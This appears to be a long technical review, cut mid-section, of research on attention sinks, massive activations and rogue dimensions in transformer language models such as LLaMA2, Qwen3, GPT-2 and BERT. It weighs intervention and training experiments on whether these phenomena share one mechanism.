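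The description "a single layer" fits some models better than others. The two groups agree on layer 7 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues name layer 4, whereas the table lists layers 4 and 5. The groups disagree most about LLaMA3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues place the start of the massive activation in layer 6, and in layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* finds that the first token already has a large norm and a stable direction after two layers. The groups may be using different criteria for when a massive activation begins.

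### What normalisation does to the vector

A value of 2,600 never reaches an attention head directly, because normalisation comes first. Take a token with 4,096 channels, with 2,600 in one, −1,500 in another and values near 0.2 in the rest. Its length is

√(2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) ≈ 3,002

RMSNorm multiplies every channel by √4,096 / 3,002, or about 0.0213. The two large values become about 55 and −32, and each 0.2 becomes about 0.004. Without the two large values, normalisation would have turned each 0.2 into about 1, so the massive activations make the other channels more than 200 times smaller than they would have been.

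The ordinary channels hold whatever distinguishes one token from another, and normalisation shrinks their values to almost zero. If two tokens had the same two large values and exactly opposite values in all other channels, their normalised vectors would still have a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

The size of the massive activations hardly matters either, as long as their ratio stays the same. Mingjie Sun and colleagues list four for LLaMA2-7B, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Suppose the first two belong to one token and the other two to another. Normalisation turns the first pair into about 55.1 and 32.5, and the second into about 55.0 and 32.7. The next block therefore receives nearly the same input from both tokens, even though one token's values were about three times as large as the other's. Shangwen Sun and colleagues confirmed this on real activations. They found that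 the vectors of affected tokens vary before the amplifying block, but have a cosine similarity close to 1 afterwards.

### From nearly identical keys to a sink

A head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalised vector by the key matrix W_K. Only two channels are large in the example, so

key ≈ 55 · w_a − 32 · w_b

where w_a and w_b are the rows of W_K for those two channels. Both rows are trained weights, which means that the key is practically the same in every text. Many models then rotate queries and keys according to their positions, a step this formula leaves out. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of affected tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions, although a head in LLaMA2-7B has 128.

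Whether a fixed key attracts attention also depends on the query, because both determine the logit. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. Those heads attend to the sink unless another token's key matches the query more strongly. In other heads, the queries fit ordinary keys at least as well, and no sink forms even though the same massive activation is present. This is why a sink affects many heads but not all.

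*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat have much longer residual vectors than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. The attention they receive must therefore come from the angle between query and key, not from the key's length.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues observed that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, immediately after those activations appear. They found that most attention logits between ordinary tokens are negative there, while the logits for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax turns that gap into a large share of the attention for these tokens.

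The sink's value vectors are nearly constant for the same reason its keys are. Attending to the sink therefore adds almost the same small vector to a head's output every time. In the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the combined contribution of the first word and the first full stop was nearly identical for all tokens. The researchers compare this contribution to a bias term, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

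Shi and colleagues place the start of attention sinks in the layer after the massive activation appears, but they also see a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the same layer where the massive activation appears. Attention runs before the feed-forward block in each layer, so this sink can't depend on the massive activation, which the feed-forward block hasn't written yet. The researchers attribute the sink to a stable direction that the first token's vector already has by then.

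The most direct test of whether attention heads use the massive channels comes from GPT-2, where the sink forms somewhat differently. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key therefore contributes the same amount to that token's logit whichever token is attending. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* shows that this contribution is unusually large for the first token, partly because of the massive channels. Setting the key weights for three of those channels to zero reduced average attention to the first token from 0.563 to 0.367, while doing the same to three random channels left it at 0.563. The massive channels thus account for roughly a third of this attention, and something else must produce the rest. Removing the query bias lowered attention to the first token further, to 0.251.

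GPT-2 also identifies the first token differently. Its first feed-forward block amplifies the first token's position embedding. Giving the first token the second position's embedding cut attention to it to just 0.017.

### What happens without the values

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested whether models depend on massive activations by setting them to zero, or to their average over 100 texts, at the layer where they first appear. The rest of the network then ran normally. LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations. The table gives perplexity on the WikiText dataset and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

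| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Values set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so the models with zeroed values had lost essentially all their ability. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values had no effect.

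The result for the mean shows that massive activations carry no information about the particular text. They vary little even before normalisation, which removes most of the variation there is. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean.

The result of setting the values to zero is harder to interpret. It shows that the trained model needs them, but not which of their effects it needs. Removing them also increases the token's other channels after normalisation, from about 0.004 to 1 in the earlier example. Every later layer then receives a vector unlike any it received at that position during training. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input, and some from the loss of the sink.

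Shi and colleagues later ran a related test on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Masking the first token's largest channels in the input to attention reduced accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.30% to 49.24%, which is chance level. When they instead masked the channels with the largest learned scales, accuracy rose to 81.03%. They argue that the sink is useful but more rigid than it needs to be, though the gain is less than one percentage point.

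### Which tokens it happens to

Almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first in a text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in that position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 developed massive activations, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them even in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings, the vectors the model starts from, were still close to their random initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

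Mistral-7B's attention sink depends on the BOS token much more than LLaMA3.1-8B's does. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that removing BOS cut Mistral's sink rate at the first position from 87.45% to 1.87%. LLaMA's fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, almost entirely because of changes in the first two layers. The paper attributes Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of preceding text. Tokens beyond that range can't attend directly to the first token, so the model is less likely to learn a sink based on position alone.

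Some models also produce massive activations at tokens after the first, as LLaMA2-7B does at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-2, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them at delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appeared only at the first token.

Delimiters come after other tokens, so the causal mask can't explain why they stand out. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trace their behaviour to the learned scale in RMSNorm. A delimiter's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the vector of scales, which makes its normalised vector unusually long in the early layers. In several heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. Attention therefore applies nearly the same fixed linear map to the delimiter as to a first token, and the same amplifier then acts on it.

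### Secondary sinks

Wong and colleagues describe "secondary sinks", which form much later in the network. Their main example is DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, working through competition mathematics problems. The first three tokens become sinks early and remain sinks, but the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 become sinks only at layer 22. Secondary sinks are usually tokens with little meaning, like most delimiters that become sinks.

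As with the first token, the final step is a feed-forward block, here in layer 22, that gives each of these tokens a much longer vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's. But the early amplifier responds to a single input direction, whereas the layer 22 block maps several mutually perpendicular input directions onto the same output. The model also seems to select the tokens gradually. Future secondary sinks and other uninformative tokens overlap in the early layers but form separate clusters by layer 19, three layers before the sinks appear.

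Secondary sinks attract less attention than the BOS token. Some last two layers, while others last 22. The larger the norm of the vector that the feed-forward block writes, the more attention the token receives and the more layers it remains a sink.

The similarity to BOS partly results from how the team searched. They first used attention weights to locate sinks in three models and noticed that the sinks' vectors pointed in the BOS direction. In their wider survey of 11 model families, they counted only tokens whose cosine similarity with BOS exceeded 0.95, so they could not have found a mid-network sink whose vector points in a different direction.

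Within those limits, the survey found secondary sinks in six families, all from Alibaba's Qwen line: Qwen2, Qwen2.5, their mathematics versions, Qwen3 and QwQ. They were more common in Qwen2-Math than in the corresponding Qwen2 models, so Wong and colleagues suggested that secondary sinks support reasoning. In DeepSeek-14B they appear at about the depth where attention to BOS is weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness. Both ideas rest on correlations, and how secondary sinks affect a model's answers is still unknown.

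## Are attention sinks and massive activations one mechanism?

In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation gives a token a nearly constant key, and many heads then attend to that token, so massive activations help cause attention sinks, at least in that model. Calling them one mechanism is a stronger claim, because it implies that neither can exist without the other. Researchers have tested this claim by altering existing models while they run and by training new models with a changed design. The experiments on existing models mostly support a close link. The new models show that sinks can form without massive activations, and give weaker evidence that massive activations can form without sinks.

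### The case for one mechanism

Mingjie Sun and colleagues suspected that models build massive activations to give attention heads a constant default. If so, a model that already has such a default shouldn't need them. They gave every head in GPT-2 an additional learned key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V ; v′ᵀ]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the head's dimension. A head that doesn't need to attend to any token can now put its attention on k′. The team trained this model, a standard GPT-2, and a GPT-2 with an extra sink token at the start of every text, and all three performed equally well. Massive activations formed in the standard model and the one with the sink token, but not in the one with k′ and v′, where the largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

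The sink token failed to help, probably because it has a row in the residual stream like any other token. Heads get a constant key from it only if some block first makes that row constant, whereas k′ is a trained weight and is constant from the start. The experiment is good evidence that models learn massive activations for their effect on attention. It is weaker evidence that sinks and massive activations are one mechanism, because k′ can serve the same function as a sink without any massive activation. The team tested only a small GPT-2.

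Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues worked on a finished model, LLaMA3-8B. In the first layer, they kept what the attention block wrote to the BOS token and dropped what the feed-forward block wrote:

x_BOS ← x_BOS + Attn(x_BOS)

The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 and stayed there through all later layers. The BOS token's vector, usually at least 100 times as long as the other tokens' vectors, stayed at most twice as long. This is the strongest single result for the view that attention sinks and massive activations are one mechanism, because a single write to a single token accounts for both.

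Some of the same paper's evidence is weaker. The correlation between the BOS token's norm and the sink rate averaged only 0.58 across models, partly because the norm is large in almost every layer of LLaMA3-8B, which leaves little variation to correlate. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages, so removing one stage isn't a full test in those models.

Chen and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that no experiment of this type can show that the sink depends on the size of the values. Dropping a feed-forward write changes both the length and the direction of the token's vector, but attention heads read a normalised copy that keeps only the direction.

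There is also evidence that both phenomena start when a token attends only to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* forced the 16th token of a text to do this, as the first token always does. Massive activations and a sink both appeared at that token in all five models tested. The sink rate there rose from under 1% to 84% in LLaMA2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. A common origin would explain why the two usually occur together even if neither causes the other.

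### Clamping the channels in three models

Hengyu Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, targeted only the massive channels. Li held the three largest at zero or at their median for the layer throughout the residual stream, and measured the average attention to the BOS token.

| Model | Attention to BOS, normal | Attention to BOS, channels clamped |
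|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |

Clamping three random channels in Llama-3-8B changed almost nothing. The sink in that model therefore depends on the massive channels, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had found with a cruder method. The sink remained in the other two models.

If Li averaged over all positions, clamping may have flattened nearly every attention pattern in Llama-3-8B, not just the sink. Li describes the effect as surgical because the attention that tokens pay to themselves barely changed (0.047 to 0.044), and neither did their attention to the previous token (0.046 to 0.040). But these values are also close to those for perfectly even attention, which in a 128-token text, the length Li used, averages 0.042 to BOS, 0.042 to the token itself and 0.035 to the previous token. The entropy of the attention weights,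 which measures how widely they spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84, close to the value of about 3.88 for perfectly even attention.

The clamped models were also barely working. Their loss rose from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping random channels added at most 0.18. Giving every token in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability would yield a loss of 11.8, so at least one clamped model did worse than uniform guessing. Li tested only eight texts, and points out that holding channels fixed throughout the network is a stronger intervention than changing a few values once.

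Li clamped only three channels per model, so others might have sustained the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia. This is less of a worry for Pythia-410m. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked that model through training and found that the same three channels, 130, 357 and 966, ranked highest from about step 4,000 until training ended at step 143,000. By then a wide gap separated the leading channels from the rest.

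The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, where zeroing the key weights for three massive channels removed about a third of the attention to the first token. Normalisation may explain the difference. It shrinks the token's ordinary channels before the key weights apply. Clamping happens before normalisation and leaves the ordinary channels large, so they could attract attention themselves. In GPT-2, these channels include the first position's embedding, which the sink also depends on.

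Li attributes the split to architecture, since Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and the other two use the older LayerNorm. Comparing three models can't establish that, because Llama-3-8B is also about 20 times the size of Pythia-410m and was trained on different data.

The order in which massive activations and sinks appear doesn't settle whether they are one mechanism either. Li found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. They never appear after the sink, as we would expect if they caused it. But removing them left the sink in place in GPT-2 and Pythia, where they clearly come first.

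### Training models in which they come apart

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained new models instead of changing a finished one, since changes can break it. Their baseline is a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion parameters, and each variant differs from it in one way. They say they trained on 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 10 billion in total.

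Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which at least one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The table shows some of their results.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, input normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
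| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 64 instead of 128 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head dimension 8, with 512 heads instead of 32 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Conditional gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One conditional gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
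| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation at the end of each block, before its output joins the residual stream:

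H_(i+1) = H_i + Norm(F_i(Norm(H_i)))

RMSNorm limits each channel of a 4,096-channel vector to 64 (√4,096) times a learned scale. With the scale at 1, no single block could write a value in the thousands. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio barely changed.

A value of 520 is still large, so this may not be a clean separation. The same researchers concluded that massive activations still emerge in their model with linear feed-forward blocks, which reached only 688, and in one with extra attention layers in place of those blocks, which reached 637. To count 637 as massive but 520 as suppressed, they would need to know how large the ordinary values were, and they don't report medians.

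The medians matter because a massive activation works by dominating its row. Suppose two tokens each have a value of 92 in the same channel, and their other 4,095 channels are unrelated. If the ordinary values are around 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B, the rows have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and remain nearly identical after normalisation. If the ordinary values are around 2, the similarity is only 0.34. An activation of 92 is below Mingjie Sun and colleagues' minimum of 100 for a massive activation, but it might still have the same effect.

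DynamicTanh is the strongest case because it avoids this difficulty. It replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function that squeezes each channel separately into a limited range. Even a massive activation of 2,600 can't wipe out the rest of the row, because nothing divides the row by its length. The model still had more sinks than the baseline, at 61.0%, again mostly on the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues say that it forms them in other ways, but don't identify these. A model can therefore learn sinks without the pathway that LLaMA2-7B uses.

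The main evidence for the opposite case, massive activations without sinks, comes from the long-position runs. These runs calculated the loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120, so the model was never directly trained to predict the early part of a text. The largest activation rose to 42,365, about 11 times the baseline, and the sink ratio fell to 8.0%. Together with the DynamicTanh result, this gives a double dissociation, in which each phenomenon occurs largely without the other.

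However, the team calculated the sink ratio on 64-token texts for every model, and this model was not trained to predict anything at positions that early. Its heads might form ordinary sinks 2,000 tokens into a text. Measuring the attention there would settle the question.

Another row avoids this problem. With 512 small heads in place of 32 large ones, the largest activation was 1,205, about the same as the 1,264 that Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-13B, but only 11.0% of heads had a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* also reports that when a text consisted of one token repeated 64 times, Llama-3.2-3B developed massive activations at every position while its attention stayed spread out. But a head has little basis for distinguishing identical tokens, so this result is weak evidence about normal text.

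Some of the other rows support the view that sinks and massive activations are one mechanism. Both decline with each reduction in head dimension from 128 to 8. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain the loss of sinks geometrically: with only eight dimensions, there is little room to separate the sink's key from the others. The activations presumably shrink because they are less useful to the model. However, the models with small heads also predict text less well, and in these experiments sinks tend to be rarer whenever training goes badly.

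The rows in which sinks and massive activations both remain large are less informative than they look. Doubling the training raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation. Removing weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero during training, tripled the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and reduced the sinks. But the size of a dominant value hardly matters after normalisation, so tripling it should have almost no effect on sinks even if massive activations cause them.

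### Why a gate removes both

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. In the conditional version, the model calculates this factor from the token's current vector, so it can vary with the text. For a head that matches brackets, the factor can be close to zero when there are no brackets, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream regardless of which tokens it attends to.

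A gated head doesn't need a sink. Without sinks, the model doesn't need a constant key, so a massive activation would serve little purpose. This would explain why gates for each head or each channel nearly eliminate both sinks and massive activations.

Results from the other gates support this explanation. A fixed gate has the same value in every text, so it can't switch a head off only when the head isn't needed, and most sinks remained with it. Gates computed only from the token's position or its original embedding had the same limitation and left sink ratios of 41.1% and 31.1%. A single gate per token can respond to the text, but it turns all heads up or down together. With this gate, the sink ratio was 31.2%, two-thirds of the baseline, while the largest activation fell by more than 90%.

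*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) disagrees on this point and lists gating among the changes that remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. This matches the results for a single gate per token but not for separate gates per head or channel, so the outcome probably depends on how finely a gate can control the heads.

### Do sinks cause massive activations?

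Within a single forward pass of LLaMA2-7B, massive activations lead to attention sinks. Chen and Yao argue that over the course of training, sinks instead lead to massive activations. They start by asking why training would produce such enormous values when normalisation discards the size of a vector.

Their answer involves gradients, the signals that tell each part of a model how to change during training. If token t gives token s an attention weight of a_ts, and g_t is the gradient that arrives at token t's attention output, then the gradient on the value vector of s is

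∇v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

A token that receives a lot of attention also receives a lot of gradient. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, every token gives 80% of its attention to the first. If every gradient were μ, the first token's value vector would receive 800μ, and each other token's would receive 0.2μ on average. Real gradients differ and partly cancel, but Chen and Yao found a sharp spike in gradient, which they call a gradient sink, at the first token in models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

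RMSNorm can reduce this pressure. A gradient that passes back through it shrinks in proportion to the token's root-mean-square value (RMS), which is its norm divided by √d:

‖∇x‖ ≤ (largest learned scale) · ‖∇y‖ / RMS(x)

Here x is the vector before normalisation and y is the vector after it. The earlier token with values of 2,600 and −1,500 has an RMS of about 47, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary token. For the same incoming gradient, the limit on its gradient is therefore about 235 times lower than the ordinary token's. In this account, training produces massive activations where gradients accumulate, and the activations dampen those gradients.

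Chen and Yao tested this with a modification they call V-scale, which shrinks value vectors that are already short:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

V-scale keeps 90% of a value vector's length if its squared length is nine times the constant C, but only 10% if its squared length is a ninth of C. Because sinks have short value vectors, V-scale mainly affects them, and it also weakens the gradients that flow back through them. V-scale isn't used to calculate the attention weights. Models trained with it kept their sinks, which became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's norm fell clearly. Their validation loss was slightly lower than the baseline's.

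The test is well designed, but it doesn't completely isolate gradients, because V-scale also makes it easier for a sink to contribute nothing to a head's output. If massive activations exist partly to keep that contribution small, V-scale would also make them less necessary in this way. The models were small, and Chen and Yao measured the norm of the whole token instead of single large values.

McClendon and colleagues removed the large channels of a sink token one at a time and found that the gradient followed the RMS of the whole token, with no special role for the largest channel. Removing that channel changed the RMS by only about 5%. So the gradient account explains why a sink token's row should be long, but not why most of the length should come from two or three channels. They ran these controls on a 51-million-parameter model in which many channels are large. In LLaMA2-7B, two channels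 make up nearly the whole length of the row, so removing one would have a much bigger effect.

The gradient account also gives only a minimum size for massive activations. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay determines their final size. The activations peak and then decline during training, and the peak is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak. Without weight decay, the researchers saw no peak.

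The long-position runs are harder for Chen and Yao's account to explain. If sinks create the pressure that massive activations relieve, a model with few sinks should have small activations, but the largest activation reached 42,365. The account could still be right if that model has sinks at later positions that the 64-token test missed, but then the run would no longer be an example of massive activations without sinks.

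Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, had already described a feedback loop during training. Their toy task had a vocabulary of 64 characters. After one of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger, and otherwise it had to predict the next character from the current one alone. A one-layer model learned to use its attention head only for copying, and everywhere else the head attended to the BOS token. As more attention went to BOS, training shrank the BOS value vector, because anything it added to the output was noise. With a smaller value vector, attending to BOS added less noise, so the head attended to it more.

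The loop links sinks to small value vectors and doesn't require massive activations. When Guo and colleagues trained their toy models with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the long BOS vectors disappeared and the sinks stayed. Replacing softmax with a function that lets attention weights be zero removed both. The optimiser result separated sinks from massive activations two years before Shangwen Sun and colleagues' experiments, but only in toy models.

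McClendon and colleagues' measurements suggest that Adam matters because it scales up small but persistent gradients. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large channels were around 0.0001, far too small to offset a weight decay of 0.01 until Adam rescaled them.

### What sinks are for

In most explanations, a sink lets a head do almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In that head, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

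Barbero and colleagues mainly ask why a model benefits from having so many idle heads. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens become hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. A sink slows this down. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in each layer, every other token's weight is a fifth of what it would have been. One token's influence on another along a path through three attention layers then drops by a factor of 125.

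Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread to the other tokens' vectors much more without the BOS token. However, a model trained with BOS may behave oddly without it, a common weakness of such tests. The theory also predicts that larger models need more sinks, and they found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads in LLaMA 3.1 405B.

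*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the idea by giving sinks and massive activations separate roles. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing their attention away from one another. But those tokens now all read from the sink, so its contents could leak into them. Massive activations limit this mixing between the sink and the other tokens. This fits with how normalisation erases nearly everything token-specific from a massive row.

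If this is right, a model without massive activations should still be able to use a sink, provided something else stops the leak. The paper reports that when massive activations were entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. V-scale does something similar during training by shrinking the sink's value vector, so Chen and Yao's result fits this theory as well as their own.

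Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose a narrower purpose for sinks. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they argue that a sink helps such a head ignore distant text. As evidence, they report that sinks disappear in models trained only on later positions, a result that again depends on the 64-token measurement.

Barbero and colleagues predict that longer training texts lead to stronger sinks, and report this from their own training runs. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' result seems to be the opposite, but they deliberately left out predictions at early positions, which ordinary training on long texts includes. When they kept those predictions and raised the maximum length from 256 to 1,024, the sink ratio rose slightly, from 42.1% to 46.3%. Raising the maximum to 4,096 made no further difference.

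*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idle-head explanation with the idea that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. This can't work for the first token of a text in a model with a causal mask, because that token can't attend to later ones. Sinks at later tokens, such as full stops, could still work this way.

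### Location, cause and function

The claim that attention sinks and massive activations are one mechanism is easiest to defend on location. In standard language models, both usually occur on the same few tokens, and forcing a token to attend only to itself tends to produce both on that token. But the overlap is incomplete. More than half the heads in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' baseline had no sink, although the massive activation was available to all of them.

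In some models, massive activations cause attention sinks within a single forward pass. In LLaMA3-8B, two different methods of removing the massive activation also remove the sink. Over thousands of training steps, influence also seems to run the other way, with the need for an idle setting encouraging massive activations, since GPT-2 with k′ and v′ doesn't form them and models with conditional gates hardly do. But sinks don't always depend on massive activations. DynamicTanh models form sinks without them, and in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m the sinks survived when Li clamped the massive activation channels.

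Sinks and massive activations have different functions on nearly every account. A sink reduces what a head takes from other tokens. A massive activation makes one token's vector constant, and it may also stop that token's content from leaking or protect it from large gradients. All of these effects support the sink.

Those who think attention sinks and massive activations are one mechanism can reply that the cases separating them come from unusual designs, and that what matters is how the pre-norm models in everyday use work. This is a fair point for the Llama family. To learn why LLaMA3-8B attends to its BOS token, one should still look at the massive activation, even if an altered model works differently. But the reply doesn't cover GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which are also pre-norm models.

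The models in everyday use are also changing. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* cites Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS as recent designs from major developers meant to reduce both phenomena. Developers can instead remove only the large values that make rounding difficult and keep the sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues did this with sandwich normalisation and DynamicTanh, and their variants predicted text at least as well as the baseline.

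## Are rogue dimensions the same as massive activations?

A massive activation is one enormous value at one token, while a rogue dimension is a channel that is large at most tokens. In LLaMA2 they occur in different channels, and several recent models have rogue dimensions but no massive activations, so the two are not the same in general. But at least one channel in Qwen3-235B is a rogue dimension that also has massive activations, and the same is probably true in GPT-2. The outliers that researchers first found in BERT have some features of each.

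### Do rogue dimensions matter to the model?

The two main papers of 2021 seem to disagree about this. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one channel at a time in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In XLNet's final layer, removing the channel with a mean of 180 barely changed the predictions, but the similarity scores with and without that channel shared only 2.8% of their variance. GPT-2's rogue dimensions also had very little effect on its predictions.

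Kovaleva and colleagues, by contrast, raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two channels. Disabling two channels in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85. With those channels disabled, RoBERTa filled in the missing words in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* so that it described a blend of comedy, "dinner" and horror.

The results probably differ because the teams intervened in different layers. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the channels in every layer of BERT. When they disabled them only in the last layer, the model kept working. A test on the final layers underestimates a channel's importance because few or no layers remain to use it. It would also miss most massive activations, which models usually cancel before the output.

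During fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), BERT can apparently learn to replace whatever its two outlier channels do. Disabling both channels after fine-tuning lowered scores on nine test sets by 8.6 to 44.1 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

### BERT's outliers have features of both

Kovaleva and colleagues found that up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in BERT's outlier channels, 308 and 381, which makes these channels rogue dimensions. Under Mingjie Sun and colleagues' definition, a massive activation has to be above 100, and channel 308 can't reach that. BERT normalises each layer's output, which limits values in a 768-channel vector to about 27.7 before the model applies its learned scale and bias. The largest scale that Kovaleva and colleagues list for channel 308 is 1.67, so its values can't exceed about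 47.

Still, these channels affect attention as massive activations do. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled them, heavy attention to BERT's special tokens disappeared in the example they showed. Qiu and colleagues conclude that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations, but they treat the outlier features in GPT-style models as something else. If they are right, researchers have been using "outlier dimension" for two different things.

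Word frequency is harder to fit into this picture. Puccetti and colleagues found that values in both channels rise with a token's frequency in the training data. The correlation for channel 381 peaks in the middle layers, where removing the channel also does the most damage. For channel 308, the correlation is strongest near the input, although removing the channel matters most near the output. With both disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom. In LLaMA2-7B, however, nearly any token develops a massive activation if it comes first, even if it is rare.

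Frequency may not be the whole explanation even for BERT. Puccetti and colleagues trained a small model on text with roughly a tenth as many separators. Removing the worst outlier lowered this model's accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%, compared with a drop from 79.6% to 66.9% in the ordinary model. If the separator's high frequency were driving the outliers, they should have become less important. The researchers suggest that the model trained with fewer separators had only one outlier whose removal hurt accuracy, and therefore relied on it more.

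They also found outlier channels in a vision transformer, but none in models trained on protein sequences or audio. They attribute the absence to those models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. That explanation doesn't cover the vision transformer, whose image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

### Separate channels in LLaMA2

The most direct evidence that rogue dimensions and massive activations are different comes from Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who searched LLaMA2 for both. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if it met the *LLM.int8()* criterion on more than 90 of 100 texts. Ten channels qualified in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them contained massive activations, which were in channels 1415 and 2533 of the 7B model and channels 2100 and 4743 of the 13B model.

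The lack of overlap shows that the two are different things in LLaMA2, but it doesn't show that a channel with one is less likely to have the other. If ten outlier features and two massive channels were placed at random among 4,096 channels, they would overlap in only about one model in 200, so we would expect no overlap if the two phenomena were unrelated. By the same reasoning, even one shared channel in another model is unlikely to be a coincidence.

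The criterion probably didn't hide an overlap here. Its minimum magnitude is 6, about 30 times the median in LLaMA2-7B, and a massive channel would have qualified if it had reached 6 at even a small minority of ordinary tokens.

### Separate remedies in GPT-2

If rogue dimensions came from attention sinks, a model without sinks shouldn't develop them. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

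weight of token j = e^(logit of j) / (1 + sum of e^(logit) over all visible tokens)

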